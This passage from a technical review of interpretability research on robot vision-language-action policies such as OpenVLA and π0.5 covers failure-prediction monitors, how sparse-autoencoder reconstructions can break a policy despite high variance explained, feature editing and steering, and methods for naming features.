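They also tested whether the warning came in time. They let the policy continue four times from each saved simulator state, with some randomness, and counted how often it succeeded. They defined the point of no return as the first tested moment after which the estimated success rate never rose above 10%. Before that point, the AUROC was 0.71 with the features (95% interval 0.62 to 0.79) and 0.65 with the raw activations (0.57 to 0.74). At a low threshold, the alarm caught 88% of failures in time but also went off in 64%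 of successful attempts. At a high threshold, these figures fell to 33% and 14%.

The baseline doesn't account for differences between the tasks. OpenVLA put a book in a caddy in 80% of attempts, but put two moka pots on a stove in only 12%. A predictor that knows only the task would reach an AUROC of about 0.70 across the 500 rollouts, as calculated from the ten published success rates. The probes scored about the same early on and before the point of no return. Since layer 0 mostly contains the image, the probes may have detected little more than the scene.

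Ahmed and colleagues built a monitor from sparse-autoencoder features they had linked to concepts such as "bowl grasped". For each feature, it records whether the feature is active, how much of the recent past it was active for, and how often it switched on and off. In most of the tests, a logistic model then scores these numbers. For simulated failures, the training labels count a frame as failing only once the robot drops the object or falls behind nearly all successful attempts. Rogers and colleagues instead gave every frame the label of the whole episode. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues criticise detectors that do this because it hides when something goes wrong.

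A dense monitor that used the full activations served as the baseline for the feature-based monitor. On OpenVLA, their AUROCs were nearly equal. Both scored 1.00 on Spatial and 0.92 on Goal, while on Object the feature-based monitor scored 0.89 and the dense one 0.91. On π0.5, they scored 0.991 and 0.988, respectively. There, the feature-based monitor caught 99% of failures with 3% false alarms, and the dense one caught 95% with 6%.

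These scores are far higher than those of Rogers and colleagues, but the task was easier. The monitor on π0.5 raised its alarm a median of 10 steps after the failure began, so it mostly detected failures already under way. Failed attempts also last longer than successful ones, so a monitor could score well just by tracking elapsed time. Ahmed and colleagues tested for this with a rule that raises an alarm once an attempt outlasts 95% of successful ones. The rule responded 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 to 28 for the feature-based monitor, so the monitor wasn't just measuring time.

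For a third model, LingBot-VLA, the AUROC was 0.58 for lifting a pot and 0.72 for pressing a bell when the test used only the opening frames of each attempt. Most of the pot failures happened later, so there was little to detect in those frames. On a physical robot, π0.5's monitor reached an AUROC of 0.70 on the stove task and 0.60 on a cup-stacking task, with intervals that include chance. The operator had ended failing attempts after about two seconds, which left few frames of failure to learn from.

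In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla trained probes for action direction and gripper state on π0.5, using LIBERO. They then predicted failure from episode-level summaries of the probes' output and of attention to the image. The confidence of the action-direction probe was the strongest signal. Attention also helped, and the gripper probe was weaker. They compared these signals with the distance from an average successful episode and with probes trained on random labels. Meaningful direction labels were important, which suggests that uncertainty about where to move helps predict failure. But an episode-level summary can include frames recorded after the failure, so a live alarm would have to be tested on only the beginning of each episode.

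There is little evidence that any of these detectors work on new tasks. Rogers and colleagues tested on new attempts at the same ten tasks. Ahmed and colleagues' test set for OpenVLA included one unseen task per suite, but they combined it with new starting positions of familiar tasks in a single score. For π0.5, they tested new arrangements of objects in the same tasks. On the cup task, their best monitor raised an alarm in all six attempts where the robot failed with the second cup but in none of the four where it failed with the first, so a monitor that catches one failure can miss another even within the same task.

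*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* gives some reason to expect failure detectors to transfer partially between tasks. It found that activations during failures share much of their structure across tasks, while activations during successes are largely task-specific. If so, a detector that learns to recognise failure should transfer better than one that measures distance from past successes, at least between tasks that fail in similar ways. Training on nine tasks and scoring the tenth separately would test this without rewarding the detector for recognising which task it is.

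## Why an accurate sparse autoencoder can still stop the robot

A linear probe finds only quantities that researchers have thought to label, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels because researchers interpret the directions in its dictionary after training. Before they do, they need to know whether the dictionary captures what the policy uses, and the usual measure of an SAE's accuracy is a poor guide to that on robot policies.

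### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

An encoder turns the activation h into a list z with one strength per feature, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation of h:

z = TopK(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = Dec(z) = W_dec·z + b_dec.

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin and colleagues used a variant called BatchTopK with k = 64. It keeps the 64·B largest entries across a batch of B activations, so one activation can use more than 64 features if others use fewer. For OpenVLA, h has 4,096 numbers and z has 32,768.

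Training minimises

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·L_aux.

The second term revives dead features, which never become active, by training them to reconstruct what the active features miss. Ahmed and colleagues used an older design that penalises the sum of the active features' strengths but doesn't limit how many features can be active.

The usual quality measure is the fraction of variance explained,

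FVE = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. It is the R² of a probe, applied to the whole vector.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can explain nearly all the variance in an activation and still lose information the robot needs to move. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 30 or −30 for reasons unrelated to the task, and the second is 1 if the arm should move left and −1 if it should move right. If all four combinations are equally common, the average is zero and the total variance is 30² + 1² = 901. An SAE that reproduces the first number perfectly and always gives 0 for the second has a squared error of 1, so it explains 1 − 1/901 = 99.9% of the variance. But if this reconstruction replaces the original activation, and later layers compute sideways movement from the second number, the arm no longer moves sideways.

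### Running the robot on reconstructions

Researchers can test whether an SAE keeps what the policy needs by replacing the activation h at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction ĥ whenever the model runs, changing nothing else, and letting the robot attempt its tasks. Jin and colleagues ran this test with 10 rollouts per task on all four LIBERO suites, or 400 rollouts per layer. Unmodified, OpenVLA succeeded in 68.0% of rollouts and π0.5 in about 96%.

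| Network | Layer | Variance explained | Live features | Success with the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0 | 91.1% | 94.1% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 16 | 99.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 24 | 99.8% | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA | 31 | 99.5% | 8.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone | 0 | 98.2% | 99.9% | 96.5% |
| π0.5 backbone | 5 | 98.7% | 100.0% | 96.5% |
| π0.5 backbone | 11 | 96.3% | 100.0% | 97.8% |
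| π0.5 backbone | 16 | 99.6% | 99.9% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert | 0 | 99.7% | 40.6% | 96.5% |
| π0.5 action expert | 5 | 99.7% | 14.8% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert | 11 | 98.4% | 84.9% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert | 17 | 95.9% | 96.7% | 97.2% |

The OpenVLA layer with the highest FVE is layer 16, where the robot never succeeds. The least accurate π0.5 dictionary, at layer 17 of the action expert, did not harm the robot's performance. OpenVLA's drop in success also recurred across training runs. On the Goal suite, layer 31 dictionaries trained from different random starts gave success rates averaging 32%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points, against 76% for the unmodified policy.

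FVE also depends on which positions a researcher counts. The input to π0.5's backbone includes padding and an empty slot for a camera that LIBERO doesn't have. Across the tested backbone layers, the average FVE ranged from 96.3% to 99.6% with these positions included, and from 85.2% to 99.5% when Jin and colleagues left them out.

### Do flipped action tokens explain the failure?

Jin and colleagues attribute OpenVLA's failure to its action tokens. If token 140 scores 5.0 and token 90 scores 4.9, a small reconstruction error can reverse their order, and the mistake then spreads to the rest of the command's seven tokens and to later steps. Most failed rollouts ended in the stall described earlier, where the robot stops and the image no longer changes. By their account, layer 31 does best because no later layers can amplify an error there, and π0.5 avoids this failure because its output is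 continuous.

Grant and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion. Their SAEs explained 87% to 96% of the variance in the original OpenVLA, yet success was 0% at every layer except the last. On OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs continuous numbers, they report 99.2% success in the same comparison. Their later average over all 32 layers and four suites is lower, at 80.1%, compared with 95.4% for the unmodified policy.

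However, tokens can also absorb errors. If token 140's lead over the other tokens is larger than the error, the command stays the same, whereas in a continuous policy every error changes the command a little. Switching to a neighbouring token also barely changes the movement. To do serious damage, the errors would have to select distant tokens or push the same way at every step, and the stall suggests something like this happened. Random flips should move the arm in varying directions, whereas we would expect a collapse toward zero if the reconstruction had lost the difference between left and right, as in the example.

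Continuous policies can also fail this test if the SAE discards too much. Grant and colleagues found that X-VLA's success rate fell from 95.2% to 50.6%, although its SAEs explained about 99% of the variance. They also varied the number of active SAE features at two layers of π0.5's action expert. With 128 active features, the policy succeeded in 205 of 240 rollouts, compared with 206 without an SAE. With 32, it succeeded in only 109.

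Success on OpenVLA also depends on how much of the activation passes through the SAE. At layer 31 on the Spatial suite, Jin and colleagues got 67% success when they reconstructed the whole residual stream and 83% when they reconstructed only what the feed-forward part adds to it. The results varied a lot between tasks, but both versions used the same action tokens.

### When a few large components dominate

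At layer 16, only about 1,000 of OpenVLA's 32,768 features are live, possibly because a few directions account for nearly all the variance in the activations. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) similarly found adequate reconstruction, many dead features and fewer than 1,000 live ones in the image generator FLUX.1, and suggested that a small part of the residual stream might contain most of the variance. The shortage of live features can't be the direct cause of the failure at layer 16, because OpenVLA's layer 0 has 94.1% live features and also scores 0%, while layer 5 of π0.5's action expert works well with about 150 live features.

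Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much error this can hide in language models. A few numbers in the residual stream can be so large that most of the variance lies along one direction, the first principal component. If that direction holds a share w₁ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of the rest ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w₁).

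In the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. The SAE for OpenVLA's layer 16 leaves 0.1% of the total variance unexplained. If the main direction held 99% of the variance in that layer, the SAE would miss 10% of the rest, or half of the rest if the main direction held 99.8%.

It is uncertain whether OpenVLA has such a direction where it matters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the large values are mostly at the first token, and excluding it reduced w₁ from 97% to 3%. In Qwen, w₁ stayed at 99.7%. Jin and colleagues recorded OpenVLA while it was generating action tokens, and *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that the last of these passes usually contains just one position. The first token may therefore rarely appear in the training data. Jin and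 colleagues also normalised the activations, which can remove most of the problem, depending on the method.

Jin and colleagues found more direct evidence that the SAEs lose information relevant to behaviour. They trained classifiers to predict from a whole OpenVLA rollout whether it had succeeded. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On the Spatial suite, the classifier was 97.6% accurate with the original activations and 79.4% accurate with the SAE's feature strengths. The gap was smaller on the other suites, between 1.6 and 10.2 percentage points.

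### A comparison that would separate the causes

OpenVLA-OFT's better results don't prove that the action format is responsible, because its designers changed more than the output. *VLA-Trace* (2026) notes that OpenVLA-OFT also lets positions attend in both directions and receives the robot's own state as input. It outputs eight commands at a time and is a stronger policy to begin with, so the same disturbance may harm its performance less. Grant and colleagues argue that the action format must be decisive because both models have 7 billion parameters, but this rules out only size as an explanation.

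They also fed both models the same images and found that their average activations had a cosine similarity above 0.999 in layers 1 to 15, falling to between 0.917 and 0.938 in the last layer. The early layers could still differ, because large components can dominate cosine similarity as well as variance. In the two-number example, (30, 1) and (30, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.998 even though one means left and the other right.

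A controlled test would train two versions of one policy with the same backbone, data, attention, inputs and chunk length. One version would output each action number as one of 256 tokens, and the other would predict the numbers by regression. Researchers would then fit SAEs to both in the same way. If action tokens are the cause, only the version that outputs tokens should fail.

Some tests need only the existing OpenVLA. Researchers could compute each command as the probability-weighted average of the tokens' values instead of taking the top token. This would remove abrupt flips from the executed command but leave the SAE's error unchanged. They could also add random noise of the same size as the reconstruction error. If the robot kept working, the size of the error could not explain the failure, and the SAE would have to be losing something specific.

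Delisle and Tan's repair could test for a dominant direction. It removes the main direction from h, trains the SAE on the remainder and adds the removed component back unchanged after reconstruction. In Qwen, this reduced the error outside the main direction by 33.9%. If it also restored OpenVLA's success rate, that would mean the SAEs had been using too much of their capacity on one direction.

### Averaging over token positions

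An SAE can process each token position separately, or researchers can first average all positions into a single vector x, as Buurmeijer and colleagues did for their probes. Every position i then receives the same reconstruction:

ĥᵢ = Dec(Enc(x)).

Averaging activations across the 50 action positions in π0.5's expert gives one list of features per forward pass, which is easier to interpret, but it erases every difference between the positions. For example, if two positions hold (30, 1) and (30, −1), averaging them gives both (30, 0), even if the sparse autoencoder reconstructs that average perfectly.

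Grant and colleagues compared the two methods on five models, replacing one layer at a time. They also tried a third version that processes positions separately but adds a temporal-contrast term to the training loss. The table gives average success rates across layers.

| Model | Unmodified | Separate positions | Averaged positions | Temporal contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (expert) | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% | 71.5% |
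| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% | 46.2% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% | 23.5% |
| SmolVLA (expert) | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% | 35.1% |
| GR00T N1.5 (action transformer) | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% | 76.2% |

The averaged SAEs for π0.5 had an R² above 95%, yet the policy almost never succeeded with them. The score probably measures how well the SAE reproduces the average, so it doesn't include what averaging removed. The collapse doesn't depend on one choice of k, the number of active features. Keeping positions separate worked better than averaging in all 16 combinations of suite, layer and k, with k set to 32 or 128.

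Grant and colleagues suggest that X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T tolerate averaging because their activations differ little between action positions. This explains why averaging does no harm, but not why it helps X-VLA so much. Averaging may help by cancelling some of the noise between positions. At X-VLA's first layer, the averaged SAE had a relative error of 0.6%, compared with 1.0% for separate positions.

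SmolVLA's result may have a different cause. Because of how its code runs, Grant and colleagues could replace only what the feed-forward part adds to the residual stream, while on the other models they replaced the whole stream. Everything already in SmolVLA's stream bypassed the SAE, so neither method could do much damage.

The results for π0.5's backbone on the Object suite call for similar caution. Averaging activations gave 0% success at layers 0 to 12 but 60% to 85% at layers 14 to 17. Grant and colleagues conclude that activations in the late layers vary little by position. But a change after layer 14 can reach the action expert only through the keys and values of layers 15 to 17, and a change after layer 17 can't reach it at all. The robot may have kept working because the expert hardly used the averaged activations.

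The best method also depends on what the SAE must preserve. In X-VLA's vision-language encoder, Grant and colleagues added a signal that restores a missing instruction. The robot completed the chosen task in 54 of 90 rollouts when they kept positions separate, but in only 2 when they averaged them.

The temporal-contrast term rewards the SAE for giving consecutive timesteps similar features. For a list of strengths z(t), it compares the list from the previous timestep, z(t − 1), with lists zⱼ from other examples in the batch:

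L_contrast = −log[exp(s(z(t), z(t − 1))) / Σⱼ exp(s(z(t), zⱼ))],

where s is cosine similarity and the sum includes z(t − 1) itself. In language, this is meant to favour features that persist from word to word. At layer 8 of π0.5's expert, it raised the similarity between neighbouring timesteps from 0.857 to 0.997. The SAE still explained about 97% of the variance, but every model did worse than with separate positions and no contrast term. Approaching a bowl and closing the gripper around it can be only a few timesteps apart, so nearly identical features blur a difference that the policy needs. Grant and colleagues tried only one weight for the term, and a smaller one might do less damage.

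### Editing without replacing the activation

Researchers don't have to run the robot on the full reconstruction to change a feature. They can encode h as z, change some of the strengths to get z′, and add only the difference:

h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z).

The decoder's offset and all unchanged features cancel. If the edit multiplies the strength of every feature in a set S by α, what remains is

h′ = h + (α − 1)·Σ zᵢ·dᵢ, summed over the features i in S,

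where dᵢ is the direction of feature i. In the two-number example, let h = (30, 1), and let one feature have the direction (1, 0) and the strength 30. The SAE's reconstruction is (30, 0). To halve the feature, a researcher sets its strength to 15. Replacing the activation gives (15, 0), and the instruction to move left is gone. Adding the difference gives

h′ = (30, 1) + (15, 0) − (30, 0) = (15, 1),

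which changes the feature and keeps the instruction. The same method protects differences between positions. With an averaged SAE, (30, 1) and (30, −1) become (15, 1) and (15, −1).

This explains why Grant and colleagues' pooling results depended on how they wrote the result back into the model. When they added the difference instead of replacing the activation, success with averaged SAEs in single matched tests rose from 0.0% to 73.3% on OpenVLA-OFT, from 2.0% to 82.0% on GR00T and from 3.3% to 100.0% on X-VLA. They have no such result for π0.5, where averaging did the most damage. The replacement scores for GR00T and X-VLA are far below the averages in the table, so these tests aren't typical of the models as a whole.

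Grant and colleagues add that the choice makes no difference for SAEs that process positions separately, but the equation shows that this is true only if the reconstruction is perfect. Otherwise the two versions differ at each position by the reconstruction error, h − Dec(z), and on the original OpenVLA that error was enough to stop the robot.

If z′ equals z, the difference is zero and the method returns h exactly, however bad the SAE is. A working robot is therefore not evidence that the SAE is good when researchers use this method, and they still need the replacement test to judge it. But they can make edits at layers where replacement fails. Ahmed and colleagues, using a differently trained SAE, moved OpenVLA's arm by editing single features at layer 20, which lies between two layers where Jin and colleagues' reconstructions almost never worked.

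The method also cannot change anything the SAE failed to capture. In the example, no change to the feature can make the arm go right, because the direction of movement exists only in the part the SAE missed. If a researcher removes a feature and the robot behaves as before, the policy may not depend on that information, or it may still be getting it from the reconstruction error.

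## Naming features without text

An SAE produces a numbered list of features, and researchers still have to find out what each one stands for. With a language model, they run many documents through the model, pull out the passages on which one feature is most active and look for what these have in common. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic isolated in Claude and used to steer the model.

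A second language model can read the examples and write a short label for the feature. To test the label, researchers give it to a model with new passages and ask it to predict where the feature will be active. If the label "Golden Gate Bridge" is right, the feature should be active on a new sentence about that bridge but not on one about a bridge in Brooklyn. Because the examples are text, researchers can automate both steps and repeat them for thousands of features.

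A feature in a robot policy is active during part of an attempt at a task, so researchers have to interpret it from camera images, the robot's state and its commands. If a feature is active whenever the open gripper hovers over a bowl, it might stand for the bowl, the low hand, the coming grasp or the stage of the task. Probes have the same ambiguity. With a language model, researchers can separate the possible meanings by writing sentences that contain one and leave out the others, but with a robot policy they have to build a new scene and run the robot in it.

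Robot data also contains few independent examples. The 1,693 LIBERO demonstrations that Swann and colleagues used cover 40 tasks in only about 20 visual environments. A feature that is active in every demonstration with a stove may respond to the stove, the task or the table in those scenes.

### General and memorised features

Swann and colleagues trained SAEs on π0.5 and OpenVLA and labelled features by watching video alongside plots of feature strength. They called a feature interpretable if its activity consistently matched a recognisable event or visual state. They randomly sampled 20 features from each of six combinations of model, dataset and layer, and judged 95 of the 120 (79%) interpretable.

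An interpretable feature need not be useful beyond one situation, so they also sorted features into two types. A general feature responds to the same kind of event across many episodes, such as any grasp. A memorised feature responds to a specific episode, scene or narrow version of a task. To sort thousands of features automatically, they calculated four statistics for each:

- coverage c, the share of episodes in which the feature is active at least once
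- onset count o, how often it switches on per episode, counting only episodes in which it is active
- magnitude a, its average peak strength in those episodes
- run length r, how long it stays on each time, as a fraction of the episode

They labelled 15 general and 15 memorised features by hand and fitted a logistic regression. For LIBERO it gives

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89·o + 1.80·c + 0.52·a − 0.36·r), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

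By this rule, 97.4% of the features in the backbone of π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO were memorised. The figure was 89.2% for the version fine-tuned on DROID, a larger and more varied dataset for which a separate rule was fitted. For OpenVLA it was 99.6%.

The LIBERO formula will usually classify a feature as memorised if it responds to an event that happens once per attempt, such as the only grasp in a task with one object. A feature that switches on once per episode starts with a score of −4.20 + 1.89 = −2.31. If it does so in every episode, coverage adds 1.80, which brings the score to −0.51 and the probability of counting as general to about 38%. Only a peak strength near 1 could raise that probability above 50%.

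Swann and colleagues found that their classifier labels some apparently general features as memorised. Feature 1939 is active at the start of 73% of LIBERO episodes, across scenes and tasks, and seems to represent the arm's home position. Because it has one onset per episode and an average peak of 0.037, the classifier gives it only about a 27% probability of being general. In DROID, a feature for grasping lids responds to metal, glass, paper and plastic lids in different scenes. The classifier also labels this feature as memorised, because few episodes involve lids and the feature stays on for nearly all of each one that does. The researchers conclude that they probably undercount general features and that comparisons between datasets are more meaningful than the absolute shares.

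The 30 labels are also a weak basis for classifying more than 20,000 features. The LIBERO classifier labelled all 30 correctly when each was held out in turn, but the researchers had excluded ambiguous features, and their labelling criteria included the same kind of statistics that the classifier uses. No errors in 30 cases is compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%. At that rate, the classifier would mislabel about 200 features in layer 5 of the LIBERO model's backbone, where it found only 32 general ones.

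Even the comparison between datasets is complicated. The two π0.5 figures come from different classifiers, and both include layer 17 of the backbone, whose output never reaches the action expert. For OpenVLA, the paper names a version fine-tuned on the Spatial suite but takes the activations from the Goal suite. The researchers may well be right that more varied training data produces more general features, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

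Calling a feature "memorised" can also overstate what the statistics show. A feature that is active in only one scene may represent something visible there, and its activity does not necessarily mean the policy is replaying a demonstration.

### Steering as a test of a label

A label based on video shows only that a feature correlates with a behavior, so Swann and colleagues tested two of the general features by adding their directions to layer 5 of π0.5's backbone from the tenth timestep onwards. Feature 128 is normally active when the gripper is lined up above an object before a grasp. Adding it made the robot approach the object in each of three tasks and hover above it without picking it up. Feature 1902 is normally active while the robot carries an object, and grows stronger near the destination. Adding it made the robot skip the grasp and move straight to the destination, and in one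 task the robot hit the basket and pushed it aside.

The two edits produced different behaviour, each matching its label, which is much better evidence for the labels than the video alone. Hovering is the less specific result, since a policy might also stall above an object because the edit disrupted the grasp. The researchers describe these trials through trajectories and videos, and report no success rates or comparisons with matched random directions for the same tasks. They also warn that many features with clean activity patterns had weak or unpredictable effects when used for steering.

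Ahmed and colleagues argue that the high share of memorised features is a product of the method. Swann and colleagues averaged all token positions before training their SAEs and had people choose the labels. Ahmed and colleagues instead trained on every position separately and fixed a list of possible names in advance, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". For each feature and name they calculated

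precision = share of the feature's activations during which the name is true

recall = share of the name's true cases in which the feature is active.

A name had to reach a minimum on both measures. If several did, the one with the highest recall became the feature's name, provided it also passed on episodes not used to choose it. The activations had to come from several episodes, so that a single long grasp could not confirm a name.

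Names for many features passed, but no name for an individual neuron or random direction in the same policy did. The researchers also took OpenVLA features named after movements and clamped them to a high value. For 12 of 14 movements, the arm then moved as named in at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%.

This shows that some features keep their meaning on new episodes, which Swann and colleagues' classifier could not test. It doesn't settle what share of features is general, because the two studies define "general" and train their SAEs differently. Training on separate positions is not enough by itself. When Swann and colleagues tried a version that still averaged each camera image into one vector, the features were less interpretable and fewer than ten per layer were general.

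A fixed list also brings back a limitation of probes, since it covers only the concepts someone thought to include. A direction can have the correct name and still have the wrong sign, as happened with Ahmed and colleagues' directions in π0.5's action expert.

### Starting from events

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin and colleagues first found recurring events in the robot's behaviour without looking at any features, then scored every active feature on how closely it tracked those events.

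They looked for the smallest set of waypoints that, when joined by straight lines, stays within a fixed distance of the recorded path of the robot's hand. Waypoints tend to fall where the hand changes direction, for example when it stops descending and begins to lift. Most suites had about four waypoints per rollout, and LIBERO-Long had six or seven.

The researchers described each waypoint by an embedding of five images around it, the position of the hand and gripper, and how far into the rollout it occurred. They gave the images the most weight, because the robot may grasp and release objects in nearly the same place, so position alone does not identify an event. They then grouped similar waypoints within each task and kept the groups that appeared in at least half of the task's rollouts. This left 173 recurring events for OpenVLA and 172 for π0.5.

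They then compared each feature's strength with three patterns in a window from five steps before the event to five steps after it. A pulse peaks at the event, a step up switches from low to high, and a step down does the opposite. For a pattern q and a feature with strength z, the score of one window is

s = max(0, Σ q(δ)·z(t + δ)), summed over δ = −5, …, 5.

Each pattern has an average of zero and a norm of 1, so a feature that stays at 100 scores 0, and one that jumps from 0 to 1 at the event scores about 1.65 on the step-up pattern. Features are ranked by the best pattern's scores, averaged over rollouts and events.

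For OpenVLA, a vision-language model also generated a short phrase for each event from image sequences. These phrases describe the events and do not affect the ranking. A feature that ranks highly near releases might represent the release, the empty gripper or the withdrawal that follows. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

The method can miss slips, which may not show in the hand's path, but it selects features worth testing without anyone having to watch video of each one.

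### What happens when a feature is removed

To test whether the event ranking finds features that affect task success, Jin and colleagues set one feature at a time to zero for a whole rollout. They compared the ranking with two simpler ones, one based on average strength near events and the other on average strength over the whole task. They also tested random active features that none of the three rankings had selected. They used the top five features from each ranking on OpenVLA and the top three on π0.5. The table shows the average change in success rate in percentage points.

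| Network and layer | Event ranking | Strength near events | Strength over task | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, 31 | −19.2 | −4.2 | −4.5 | +0.7 |
| π0.5 backbone, 0 | −2.2 | −1.4 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| π0.5 backbone, 5 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| π0.5 backbone, 11 | −2.7 | −2.2 | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| π0.5 backbone, 16 | −0.7 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| π0.5 action expert, 0 | −96.4 | −96.4 | −96.4 | −0.7 |
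| π0.5 action expert, 5 | −95.6 | −96.2 | −96.2 | −23.4 |
| π0.5 action expert, 11 | −96.4 | −96.2 | −96.4 | −8.1 |
| π0.5 action expert, 17 | −81.2 | −96.4 | −96.4 | −7.1 |

On OpenVLA, the event ranking found features that ranking by average strength missed. Its selection barely overlapped with the other two, and its top three features caused nearly all of the drop.

Removing any single feature from π0.5's backbone had almost no effect, but the backbone still matters. When the researchers removed 16 random active features at once at layer 0, success on Goal fell from 97.8% to 8.0%. The same edit at layer 16 had essentially no effect, probably because a change that late can reach the action expert through only one remaining layer.

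In the action expert, single features from all three rankings stopped the robot almost completely. This effect is large, but it doesn't show what the features represent, because a feature that responds to the moment of release and one that is always active led to the same outcome. Changing either feature could stop the robot because all movement depends on it.

The size of the edit is part of the explanation. Removing a strong feature changes the activation more than removing a weak one. Two of the rankings are based on feature strength, so random features, which are likely to be weaker on average, are a lenient comparison.

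Jin and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test at layer 17. They reduced the top event-ranked feature to 60% of its strength and, for comparison, moved the activation equally far along directions found without an SAE. Over 200 rollouts per condition, success fell from 99.0% to 77.0% with the SAE feature, 79.5% with a principal component (one of the directions along which activations vary most), 83.0% with a single coordinate of the activation and 89.0% with a direction built from random vectors. The SAE feature lowered success the most, but its 95% interval, 74.0% to 80.0%, overlaps with the principal component's. Most of the drop seems to come from disturbing the expert at all. On OpenVLA, none of the edits in this milder test, including the one to the SAE feature, had a detectable effect.

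They also tested whether features selected using events from one task were specific to that task. For each of 30 events in LIBERO-Long, they suppressed the best-matching feature on the original task and on a different one. OpenVLA's success rate fell by 17.8 points on the original task and 17.3 on the other. For π0.5's action expert, with the feature at 70% strength, the drops were 24.0 and 26.9 points. The features apparently are involved in movements that many tasks share, such as reaching or grasping, so naming a feature after the event used to select it would be too narrow.

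A feature's number means little outside its own dictionary. When the researchers trained SAEs on the same activations from different random starts, at most two of the top five features matched. But in each of three separately trained dictionaries for layer 17, removing one of the top three features cut success on Goal by an average of 67.0 to 88.7 points.

### From collapse to a change in movement

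Jin and colleagues weakened the edit to avoid total failure, but success in π0.5 changed mostly within a narrow range of strengths. In a later experiment, the robot put a bowl on a stove in 29 of 30 attempts with one feature at half strength and in none with it at zero. Because success was nearly all-or-nothing, the researchers also measured the robot's movement.

Researchers used the bowl's maximum height as their measure in two tasks that require lifting a bowl. They scaled three ranked and three random features at layer 5 of the action expert to between zero and twice their normal strength. In one task, scaling a ranked feature to 1.5 times its normal strength raised the average lift by 7.2 cm, and all 20 attempts succeeded. In the other task, the feature that worked was a random one. It added 6.1 cm, and all 30 attempts succeeded.

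These edits do more than break the policy, since the robot completes the task in a different way. But finding one of them did not require the ranking. Also, if amplifying a feature makes the robot raise the bowl, the feature may represent something else, such as the speed of the upward movement or the distance to an obstacle. The largest effect is also likely to be partly luck, given six features per task and several strengths.

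Effects were smaller in a follow-up with other features and 30 new starting states. Amplifying a feature from the event ranking by a factor of 1.5 raised the bowl 0.9 cm higher than no edit and 2.2 cm higher than amplifying a random feature. Doubling the feature raised the bowl less, by 0.6 cm. For a milk carton, the selected feature did no better than a random one.

The researchers then replaced the instruction with an unrelated one that asked for no manipulation. The unmodified policy still put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 rollouts. When the researchers amplified the bowl feature, the lift was 4.1 cm lower than without the edit. The feature can modify a lift that the policy is already making. If it simply meant "lift the bowl", we might expect it to start a lift too, but there is no sign that it can.

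The researchers trained new SAEs on recordings from the physical robot, the one-armed setup with red and yellow chips. Suppressing selected features at layer 17 of the action expert left the hand farther from the chips named in the instruction, and stronger suppression increased the distance. Earlier layers gave noisier results. A greater distance could mean that the policy had lost track of the colour, or that it had become worse at reaching for anything. To support a label such as "red", an edit would have to reliably send the arm to the other colour, which the researchers say they have not achieved.

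### Features with more than one dimension

All of these studies assume that one direction in the policy's activations corresponds to one thing. This assumption suits a fact such as "the gripper is closed" better than a position or an angle. Suppose a policy represents which way the hand should move across the table as a point on a circle. An SAE may cover the circle with several features, one for forwards, one for forwards and left, and so on. A researcher then has several labels for parts of one quantity and has to work out that they belong together.

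*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) replaces single directions with blocks of three. An active block contributes

z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂ + z₃·d₃

to the reconstruction. The method keeps the blocks with the greatest length √(z₁² + z₂² + z₃²) and sets all others to zero as a whole. The length shows how strongly the block is present, and the position of (z₁, z₂, z₃) shows which variant of it. In the example, one block could hold the whole circle.

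The researchers found a block in π0.5 that is active on images of containers and on words for them, with related words in different regions of the block. In MolmoAct2, another open VLA, the position within one block varies with how far the gripper is open and which side of it an image patch shows. An SAE had used a separate feature for each side. Labelling a block therefore requires saying both what it represents and what changes across it.

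The comparison with SAEs is stronger than in earlier work because both methods used the same training data. That data had about 52 million activations per layer from separate token positions, roughly a hundred times as many as Swann and colleagues used. The researchers also matched the number of active values at 63, with 21 blocks of three in one method and 63 single features in the SAEs.

On MolmoAct2, individual blocks predicted quantities such as hand position better than individual SAE features did, and removing a block changed the predicted movement more than removing a feature did. Some of this difference is expected, because a block provides three values for prediction and removing it takes out three directions at once.

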